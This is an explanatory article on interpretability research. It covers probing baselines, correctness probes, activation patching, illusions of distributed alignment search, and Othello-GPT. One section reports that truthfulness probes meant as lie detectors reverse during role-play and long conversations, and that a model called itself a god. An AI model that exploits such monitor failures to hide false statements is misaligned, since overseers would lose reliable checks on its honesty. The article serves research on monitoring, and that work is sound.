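Part of Llama-2's advantage could come from identifying what a name refers to. Averaging the word vectors for "New" and "York" mixes associations from all uses of both words. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors trained on links between Wikipedia articles, in which each place or person has its own entry. These vectors are still static, but Wikipedia's editors have already identified the entity each link refers to. The table's comparison covers the places that have such a vector.

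| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Order within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The entity vectors match Pythia 2.8B on R², and for year of death they come close to Llama-2 (0.80 against 0.82). But their median error on places is twice Pythia's. R² squares the errors, so it depends heavily on a few very bad predictions and is a poor measure of how close a typical prediction is. Comparisons between probes should therefore include both R² and median error.

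The third column of the table separates coarse grouping from fine ordering. To compute it, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated what was left. A probe would score 1 if it arranged the places within each country perfectly, for example by putting Lille well north of Marseille. No method scores high. A predictor that knows only the true country, and guesses the average location of its places, gets an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For historical figures, knowing the century gives an R² of almost exactly 1, and no method orders people well within a century. Barenholtz concludes that language models do better than word vectors mostly by assigning items to the right country or century, which richer word associations could also achieve. A map or timeline should also get the order within each group right.

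This conclusion seems right for dates but too pessimistic for places. An ordinary probe can fit most of the variance without learning the order within countries, since differences between countries account for about 96% of it. Barenholtz also removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Removing the part that GloVe shares beyond country membership lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. The activations therefore contain a fair amount of information about positions within countries, and most of it isn't in the word vectors. For historical figures, the same procedure gave a correlation of just 0.13 within centuries, and removing what GloVe shares lowered it to 0.03.

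Barenholtz also left out whole continents when training the probes. Every method then had a negative R² on the missing continent, even with Llama-2. If the activations contained a single consistent map, a probe trained on four continents might be able to place a fifth. But this test is very demanding, because a probe that has never seen the Americas has to predict longitudes far outside its training range. When the missing group was a historical period, Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static embeddings stayed below 0.

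The same baseline affects claims about inner states. One study reported that activations in 25 language models separate sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88 on this task, but only 0.66 to 0.71 at telling pain from intense positive experiences, where the models did much better. In another study, Anthropic researchers found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories that never named the emotion. On similar stories written by another model, word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Stories that avoid the word "grief" evidently still contain other words associated with it. Both studies also reported effects on behaviour, which this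 baseline doesn't test.

### Why word statistics contain maps and calendars

Vectors learned only from word counts contain geographic information. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are most similar to those of places further east or west. The eastern ones included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the western ones included American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". Together, these words allow a good guess at a place's coordinates, even though no single word specifies them.

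In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain the pattern mathematically. Static embedding methods choose vectors whose dot products approximate how strongly words are associated, meaning how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. For words such as the names of months, the team found that this association depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar, so April and June are about as closely associated as September and November. The team calls this translation symmetry, because moving both words along the calendar by the same amount barely changes their association.

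The four seasons show how this produces a circle. Suppose a season's association is 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. We need four vectors with these dot products, and the following ones fit:

- spring: (1, 0)
- summer: (0, 1)
- autumn: (−1, 0)
- winter: (0, −1)

No other arrangement works, apart from rotated or mirrored versions of this one. The seasons therefore lie on a circle in the right order, although the method's only information about time was which words occur together. With more words, the vectors gain further pairs of coordinates that rise and fall two, three or more times around the circle. These faster waves are weaker if the association fades smoothly with distance. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. In two dimensions, as with the US states, the strongest components vary slowly across the map.

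This also explains why linear probes work so well. A probe can add up slow and fast waves to approximate a straight line from south to north, much as a Fourier series does. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced words, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components the probe uses and D is the property's number of dimensions. Halving this bound takes about twice as many components for years and four times as many for a map.

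The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. When the team deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, so "ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August", and a handful of such words was enough to recover the order. The theory covers static embeddings, but the team found similar shapes in large language models.

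We should therefore expect any model trained on text to have a rough map in its vectors, even if it hasn't computed locations. The map can still count as a representation, because a pattern that comes from word counts carries information about the world, and later layers may use it. But finding the map is weak evidence of further processing. Stronger evidence comes from cases where the context changes the pattern. For example, "May" is often a verb, and Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months became more regular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

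### Control tasks and untrained models

Two older checks address a different worry, that the probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the property from the activations. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label that stays the same throughout the data, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. Because the labels are unrelated to meaning, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measure decodability by subtracting the score on the random labels from the score on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity. If a probe gets 95% on real parts of speech and 70% on random ones, its selectivity is 25 percentage points.

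Control tasks work well for parts of speech, where the same words appear in training and testing, but they wouldn't have exposed the problem with New York City. Each name in that study is in either the training set or the test set, so nothing could predict random labels for the test names. The control score would be about zero, and the selectivity would be about equal to the raw score.

The other check is to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. As with Heap and colleagues' autoencoders, if the probe succeeds on the copy, the result doesn't depend on what the model learned. But a random model hasn't learned any word associations, so this check can't replace the static-embedding baseline.

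### A probe that reverses during a conversation

A probe may pass all of these checks and still fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish factual replies from false ones using activations from Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They asked yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded the activation while the model processed "Yes" or "No" as the reply.

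With no earlier conversation, the probe separated factual from false replies well on new questions. The team then put a short exchange before each question, in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers. The probe's output flipped, so it classified false replies as factual. The direction had evidently tracked something closer to "the reply that is expected here". The team then trained new probes on questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that a probe could succeed only by finding a direction that separated factual from false replies in both settings.

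Even these probes reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model talked about its own consciousness, and in the other it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The team measured the gap between the probe's scores for factual and false replies. The gap changed little for general science questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" has no undisputed answer.

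The reversal occurs even when the model didn't write the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues mostly replayed scripts from other sources as if Gemma had produced them. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one affirming its consciousness and one denying it, the probe's output swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Almost nothing changed after the model had written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. The team thinks the model adapts its activations to the role it is playing rather than changing what it "believes". Smaller models adapted less, with weaker reversals at 12 billion parameters and little change at 4 billion.

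The model may have moved information about facts to other directions, as seems to happen with the fruit grids. Or the direction may always have represented what the current speaker would assert, which coincides with the facts in ordinary use, rather than factuality itself. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because the team read the activations after the answer was already in the prompt and didn't test what those activations do. Either way, a probe trained on short prompts isn't a reliable lie detector in a long conversation, where people would most want to use one. The study used only a few conversations, so nobody knows how often such reversals happen in ordinary use.

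### Whether activations contain more than the answer

Many researchers hope that probes can find knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. If the activations showed that a confidently stated answer was wrong, a probe could warn the user. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correctness Is a Direction* (October 2026). They computed a direction from 50 questions by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, about two thirds of the way through the model. They then scored new answers by the dot product of their activations with this direction, and compared these scores with the probability the model gave each answer.

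The first version of the paper argued that activations contain much more information about correctness than the model's output does. The revised version is titled "Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not" ("hidden states" is another name for activations). Even in the first version, using the direction to choose among five of the model's own answers to each question gave accuracy 0.7 percentage points lower than using the model's default answer.

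Other work from 2026 mostly agrees with the later title. For these claims, the baseline has to include everything the output shows, such as how confident the model is. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removes 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. The remainder differs between architectures and depends on training. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improve predictions of whether an answer is correct by at most about 3 percentage points over prompt features, which is within the noise.

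*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to a baseline built from the output gave small but statistically reliable gains in AUC for a Qwen and a Llama model. The gains were 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, but only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task about whether an identifier exists in a database. On that second task, knowing which identifier the question was about already gave an AUC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement.

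On some tasks, a probe does better than the model's own output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an artificial task in which the model has to judge a statement about where an ant ends up after walking on a grid. The statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. For short paths, which the model can partly follow, a probe scored 0.70, while a score from the model's own output reached 0.59 (0.5 is chance). For long paths, neither did much better than chance. But when models wrote ordinary answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes.

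The most favourable evidence concerns numbers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen known values often estimates economic statistics better than the language model's written answer, especially for less common statistics. Part of this advantage may come from the known values, which give the linear model the statistic's range and scale. They can't explain all of it, because the estimates were also more accurate than the written answers when the training values came from other statistics. A comparison with static embeddings would show how much the names of the places or firms contribute.

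Probes for correctness have limits because whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, and a model that has learned something false may have no internal sign of the mistake. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, distinguish two kinds of false answer. Some draw on associations that the model has learned about the subject, and their activations largely overlap with those of correct answers. Others have no such basis, and their activations form a separate cluster that a probe can detect. Activations therefore seem to show whether the model recalled something about the subject, not whether what it recalled is true. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that refusal, by contrast, is the model's own decision, so its activations must encode that decision somewhere.

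### What a good score can establish

The activation at the end of "Paris" can't contain more information about the city's location than the name does, because the model computes the activation from the name. This limit on probing, which Garg cites, holds for any input and any model. Training gives the model a way to turn the name into a form from which a simple probe can read the location. A score well above the floor is evidence that the model has done this at a particular layer and token position.

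How strong a conclusion the score supports depends on the floor. Garg recommends choosing the property, the simple description and the full input before looking at any scores, and using several descriptions of increasing detail if there is no obvious choice. For a list of places, these could be letter counts, then averaged word vectors, then the true country. The first two test for information beyond spelling and word associations, and the third tests for position within a country. By these standards, Llama-2's activations contain a place's country and, less precisely, its position within that country, but there isn't good evidence that they contain a map of New York City.

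Of the four conditions, such a score addresses information and, only for the kinds of input tested, range. Holding out whole groups or adding long conversations extends that range. The error condition requires cases where the probe's reading and the model's answer are wrong in the same way. No score shows that the model uses the information. If a probe reads "France" at the end of a city's name, researchers still have to change the activation pattern to the one for Japan and see whether the model's answer about the city's currency changes from euros to yen.

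## Testing whether the model uses the pattern

A model often stores information that its next prediction doesn't need. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses sentences such as "The woman next to the counter is". Encoding the subject's gender can help the model predict a later "he" or "she", but the verb is "is" for men and women alike. A probe for gender could succeed here even though gender doesn't affect the verb. A claim that the model uses a pattern therefore has to name the output that the pattern should affect.

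Some information in a model's activations can't affect its output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP block computes 3,072 hidden values and converts them into 768 numbers for the residual stream. As Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, this conversion maps at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent directions to zero. A probe on the hidden values can read a concept from variation along those directions, but no later layer receives that variation.

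### Removing, adding and swapping a pattern

To test for use, researchers change the activation during a run. Ablation, steering and patching all follow the same steps:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and take the activation h at the chosen token.
2. Replace h with an edited version h′.
3. Run the remaining layers as usual.
4. Compare the output with that of the unedited run.

Only the second step differs. The table reuses the basketball direction u = (0.8, 0.6) and two of the earlier activations, h = (5, 1) and s = (−1, 3), whose dot products with u are 4.6 and 1.0. Steering adds 2u, and patching takes its new value from s.

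| Intervention | Formula for h′ | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (h·u)u | (1.32, −1.76) | Is the pattern necessary? |
| Steering | h + αv | (6.6, 2.2) | Is it sufficient? |
| Patching | h + ((s − h)·u)u | (2.12, −1.16) | Does it mediate the effect of the input? |

For a subspace, ablation and patching do the same along each of several perpendicular directions.

Ablation sets the activation's dot product with u to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. If the answer stays the same, the pattern wasn't necessary at that layer and position. If zero is an unusual value for the dot product, the average over many prompts is a safer replacement.

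If steering makes the model answer "basketball" for a baseball player, the added vector is sufficient for that answer at that strength. The model may still arrive at its own answers in another way. (For a property that lies on a curve, such as the day of the week, the edit should follow the curve.)

Patching takes a value from the model's run on a source prompt and inserts it while the model is answering a base prompt. Suppose replacing "Paris" with "Tokyo" in a question about currency raises the log odds of "yen" over "euro" by 6. If patching the country pattern alone raises them by 4.5, the pattern seems to pass on three quarters of the effect. Researchers have made similar swaps with game boards and with concepts in Claude.

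### Distributed alignment search

Patching requires a direction, and a probe's direction may not be the one that later layers read. In 2023, Geiger and others proposed distributed alignment search, which learns the direction from the effect of the patch. The hypothesis is an algorithm with an intermediate variable. For two-digit addition, the variable could be whether to carry a one from the ones digits to the tens:

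1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, and start with random perpendicular directions U.
2. Take a base sum, such as 27 + 64, and a source sum, such as 18 + 11.
3. Work out what the algorithm would return for the base sum if the variable had its value from the source sum. There is no carry in 18 + 11, so the answer changes from 91 to 81.
4. Patch the model's activation along U from the source run into the base run.
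5. Adjust U, but none of the model's weights, to make the algorithm's answer more probable. Over many pairs, this minimises −Σ log p(y*), where y* is the answer from step 3.
6. Test U on new pairs. The share of pairs for which the model gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The method can find a pattern spread over many neurons that nobody could have picked out by hand. But it rewards any direction that changes the output in the right way, so high accuracy needs more checking than the same accuracy with a direction chosen beforehand.

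### Controls

Each control below addresses a different reason why an edit might change the output even if the model doesn't use the pattern, or leave the output unchanged even if it does.

| Control | Explanation to exclude |
|---|---|
| A random subspace of the same size, or a random vector of the same length | Any edit this large has the same effect |
| A direction for an unrelated concept | Any meaningful direction has the same effect |
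| An edit that replaces the activation with itself | The software changes the output |
| Outputs that should stay the same | The edit damages the model in general |
| Removal at several layers, with new probes afterwards | The model restored what the edit removed |
| A patch of the whole activation | The edit creates an effect that the model doesn't produce |

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, applied several of these to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts asked for the next or previous item among the numbers 0 to 15 or the letters a to p. Shan took the activation from a prompt asking for the number before 3, subtracted the activation from a prompt asking for the number after 3, and added the difference while the model processed a request for the letter after "i". If the difference represents the operation, the answer should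 move from "j" towards "h".

Shan compared each edit with the difference for a wrong operation, 32 random vectors of the same length, and four edits that should change nothing. Of 36 planned combinations of wording, material and operation, five passed on the first set of data and three on a second set that Shan had kept aside, but only one passed on both.

The hardest test can be whether an edit leaves unrelated outputs unchanged. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, edited a small recurrent network that predicts the paths of two colliding objects. Edits to an object's velocity produced the intended path and passed the controls, but edits to its position failed the controls for specificity. For the country pattern, a comparable check would be whether the model gives the same population for the city after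 the swap.

Ablation can also mislead, because the model may restore what the edit removed. If we remove "France" from one activation in layer 10, the information may still be present at an earlier token, and an attention head in layer 12 can copy it from there. The answer then stays the same even though the model uses the pattern. Makelov and colleagues mention a related finding by McGrath and others, who saw normally inactive components take over after another component was removed. Matsutani and colleagues reduced this risk for the fruit grids by removing the subspace after every layer.

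The removal may also have been incomplete. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats with a new probe on what remains until no probe does better than chance. This can take many rounds, and the random subspace used for comparison then needs as many dimensions as were removed in total. Even then, a nonlinear component may be able to recover the concept.

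### A patch that opens an unused route

Patching can change the output in the expected way even when the model never uses the pattern. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and an example with two coordinates is enough to show it.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for French cities and −1 for Japanese ones, but no later component uses it. The second coordinate is 0 for every real input, but later layers would add it to the score of "euro" and subtract it from the score of "yen". The activation for Paris is then (1, 0) and the one for Tokyo is (−1, 0). The model predicts the right currency through some other computation.

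Now patch from Tokyo into Paris along the diagonal u = (0.71, 0.71). The dot products with u are 0.71 for Paris and −0.71 for Tokyo, so the patch adds −1.41u, which is (−1, −1):

(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now −1, and the answer moves towards "yen". Patching along either coordinate alone would not change the answer, because no component uses the first and the second is the same for both cities. Patching the whole activation would give (−1, 0), which would not change it either. Patching along the diagonal changes the answer only because it uses a difference in the first coordinate to set the second to a value that never occurs without patching.

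Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences that introduce Mary and John and then say that John gave something to someone. The model should complete these sentences with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model partly relies on which name came first. The team used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this order in the hidden values of the MLP block in layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model answer "John".

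| Patch | Loss of Mary's lead | Answers changed to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, only the part that the block's output depends on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All hidden values of the MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, only the part that the main name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

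Mary's lead is the difference between the two names' scores, so removing 100% of it makes the names level on average. Patching the direction in the MLP block removes almost half the lead, but patching the entire block slightly increases it. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't change the block's output also eliminates most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in the corresponding test. After replacing the MLP block's weights with random ones, the team found a direction in the block with a stronger effect, so such a direction can exist even if the block has learned nothing about names.

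### The reply to the criticism

Researchers who had developed distributed alignment search argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) that these directions are facts about the network's geometry and not illusions. A pattern that the model uses will usually vary partly along directions that the next component ignores, because nothing in training prevents this. So if removing the ignored part of a direction reduces its effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

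They support this with a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the input to the output, so its direction should pass any reasonable test. Patching along that direction from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives an output of 5. When Wu and colleagues kept only the part of the direction that the output depends on, the same patch gave 1.8.

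This number depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than length 1, although the patching formula requires a length of 1. If we restore its length, the output is 5 again. But the same is true of the illusory direction in this network, which lies halfway between the first and second values. With a single output, only one direction matters, and any direction that affects the output reduces to it. The test therefore can't distinguish a good direction from an illusory one in this example. This supports the reply's general point but not its calculation.

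Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They consider 4.2% a null result, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. The right name's lead can halve without changing the model's answer, for example if its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that when several components contribute to the same signal, one component needn't change the answer by itself. In a second experiment, they had trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce the source prompt's answer and would probably fail on other facts.

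That last objection seems right, and it is a reason to train and test on many facts. But the reply doesn't account for the comparison with the whole MLP block. The remaining possibility is that the block contains two patterns whose effects normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, though they think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. Both teams agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues found a direction with an accuracy of about 70%.

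### Comparing a part with the whole

In the residual stream, the learned direction changed more answers than the whole activation that contains it (74.8% against 54.8%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. Patching along a unit direction d then has an effect of approximately

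e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

If we add up these effects over a full set of perpendicular directions, we get w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching only along Δ, the direction in which the inputs differ. But patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole patch only because it also moves the activation along the second coordinate, where the two inputs don't differ. If w = (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the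 halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is the same illusion as before.

Training that rewards ever larger effects will favour such directions. On CausalGym, a set of grammatical tasks, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained the directions in fourteen models to match the effect of changing the whole input, instead of making the new answer as probable as possible. This removed most of the excess just before the output. A learned direction with a larger effect than the whole activation is therefore not better evidence of a representation, and studies should report both effects. The formula is only approximate for large edits, but patching the whole activation needs no approximation or training.

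### Joining two unrelated concepts

The illusory direction relied on a coordinate that the model does not use. *Parasite Features* shows that a patch can also combine two patterns that the model uses for different purposes. For example, one direction may separate male from female subjects while another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A patch along a mixture of the two makes the verb depend on gender, as if the model had learned to write "the man is" and "the woman are".

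Sutter and colleagues produced this result in Pythia 1B using distributed alignment search with a map that can also stretch and skew two of the dimensions. They also proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are unrelated.

Unlike that rule about gender, the hypothesis that the model carries the one in addition is plausible. The standard method doesn't find a carried one in Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible map finds a two-dimensional subspace in which patches change the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. When the team removed this subspace, however, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% on average after removing random subspaces. Patching the subspace is therefore enough to change the answer, but the subspace is hardly necessary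 for addition. The small drop could be real, and other components may have compensated for the loss, so ablation alone doesn't show whether the model normally uses the subspace.

For more evidence, Sutter and colleagues mapped the subspace by moving activations to many points in the plane and recording the output at each. For subject-verb agreement, the unpatched activations for singular sentences lay in the region where singular verbs were more likely, and those for plural sentences lay in the plural region. For the carried 1 in addition, activations for sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the other. The model's activations don't normally move in the direction that changes the answer, so the patch creates a connection that is absent in a normal run.

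### When any algorithm fits any network

Linear maps can miss patterns that lie on curves, so it is tempting to let the alignment be nonlinear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, this makes the test meaningless. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
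- Each layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network's units can be grouped to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, because each input produces a different activation, the map can compute the value of any variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can convert the result into an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm predicts. Since the map does the computation, the network only has to turn the final activation into an output.

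In experiments that went further than the theorem, the team used the Mary-and-John task and an algorithm whose variable is the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the model with 410 million parameters, a linear map came close to 100% only at the end of training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task. This favours linear maps, but the team admits it has no formal argument for preferring them.

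Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which maps are allowed, and researchers should decide this before they start searching. Li and colleagues limit probes in the same way by insisting on a simple readout. The theorem doesn't apply if the map must be linear, but this restriction still allows the false connection between gender and verbs, and it excludes real nonlinear patterns.

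Another reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When the 2025 team trained and tested on different sets of names, accuracy was low. The maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would have missed the problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the difficulty to an old one in philosophy. If a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states, then physical systems implement far too many computations. They think the best way to decide which mappings to allow is to look at generalisation and prediction.

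### Several explanations of one network

Even with sensible limits on the map, more than one explanation may fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and others, which found that researchers can align many algorithms with the same network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested a small network that takes two pairs of items and checks whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. With nonlinear maps, two algorithms fitted this network almost perfectly. One compares the items within each pair before giving the answer, and the other compares only those in the left pair before giving the answer. The two algorithms are compatible, since the second leaves out a step of the first.

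Geiger and colleagues describe a harder case, in which two circuits perform the same task. In the first, B₁ records whether the left pair is equal, B₂ records whether the right pair is equal, and the answer is whether B₁ and B₂ match. In the second, D₁ also records whether the left pair is equal, but D₂ computes the answer directly from all four items, and the output copies D₂. Changing B₁ alone always changes the answer, while changing D₁ alone never does. Yet the circuits are relabellings of each other, because B₂ is whether D₁ and D₂ match. Changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed is the same as changing D₁ and D₂ together.

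Whether the system uses the comparison of the left pair therefore depends on what we hold fixed when we change that comparison. The dispute about illusions is similar. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that after a rotation of their toy network's hidden values, the illusory direction looks like the genuine one. They prefer the original description because attention heads and MLP blocks do different kinds of work in real models, and a rotation that mixed them would complicate the explanation. Their preference is reasonable, but patching the toy network can't show that it is right.

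Researchers can still distinguish many rival explanations by testing on new inputs. For the fruit grids, a researcher could learn a subspace by swapping neighbouring fruits, then test it on distant fruits, on new grids and with a different question, such as which fruit is one step up. If the subspace contains positions, the same swap should give the right answer in each case. A subspace that only makes the model name the other fruit from the training pairs would fail when the question changed.

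## Worked cases: worlds whose true state is known

Nobody knows exactly how high a probe could score on place names. Artificial worlds remove this problem because the experimenter wrote the program that produces the text, and can compute the true state after every token and everything the text reveals about it. Researchers have used a board game, random processes with hidden states, and grids that exist only within a prompt. A model learns the game or process from a huge number of training examples but has to work out a new grid from one prompt, and this difference seems to affect how well it uses what it represents.

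### An Othello board from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. The players take turns placing a disc of their own colour, black or white. Each new disc flips every opposing disc that lies in an unbroken line between it and another disc of the same colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. A transcript lists only the squares where the players placed discs, so it doesn't contain the colours or the flips.

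In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT model on such transcripts without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They chose Othello because it has far too many possible games to memorise but is simpler than chess. The model, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers, activations of 512 numbers, and one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Most later work examines the version trained on random legal moves, which contain no strategy to learn. More than 99% of the moves this version predicts are legal.

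The team then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on a copy of the model with random weights. The model therefore seemed to represent the board in a form that no weighted sum of its activations could recover.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the labels. They replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, linear probes were right more than 99% of the time from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

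A disc's colour is the product of two other quantities. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black if m × t = 1 and white if m × t = −1. If the model represents m and t along two directions, a linear probe can compute a weighted sum such as 2m + 3t, but no weighted sum equals m × t, whereas a nonlinear probe can compute the product. Labelling discs by whether they belong to the player to move also suits the game, because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players.

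Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model uses the board state that the probe decodes by editing the activation along the probe's directions, for example to turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the current player's. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, and the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that are legal on the edited board. This is stronger evidence than an ablation would give, because the output follows the false value introduced by the edit.

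### How much of the board score comes from flips

Garg's baseline used predictors that received only a record of which player placed each disc, without any flips. They labelled 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, where chance is 46%. The maximum possible accuracy is 100%, because the moves determine the board.

| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
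| Black / white / empty, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Black / white / empty, nonlinear | 0.80 | about 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine / yours / empty, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear probe for colours does worse than the record without flips, so its score of 0.74 isn't evidence that the model tracks the game. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovers almost everything that the flips add. A linear probe can't work out the flips by itself, so the model must have computed them. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear pattern for whether the latest move had flipped a disc.

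The nonlinear result is harder to interpret. Garg trained new probes for it, which reached an accuracy of about 89%, or 45% of the headroom. The original probes reached 98.3%, which would be more than 90% of the headroom above the same floor. A nonlinear probe's accuracy evidently depends on how the probe is built and trained, which is another reason to prefer the linear version.

### A board model or a collection of local rules

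Neurons that follow simple rules seem to help compute the board state. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Lin and others had found in an early layer. If the last move was A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a useful guess but not a rule of Othello, because it doesn't depend on the colours of the discs. A4 may also have been legal because of a line in another direction, in which case the discs on B4 and C4 may not flip.

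Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically with decision trees, which predict a neuron's value from a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree that asked at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's value. Some of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty square followed diagonally by one of "theirs" and one of "mine".

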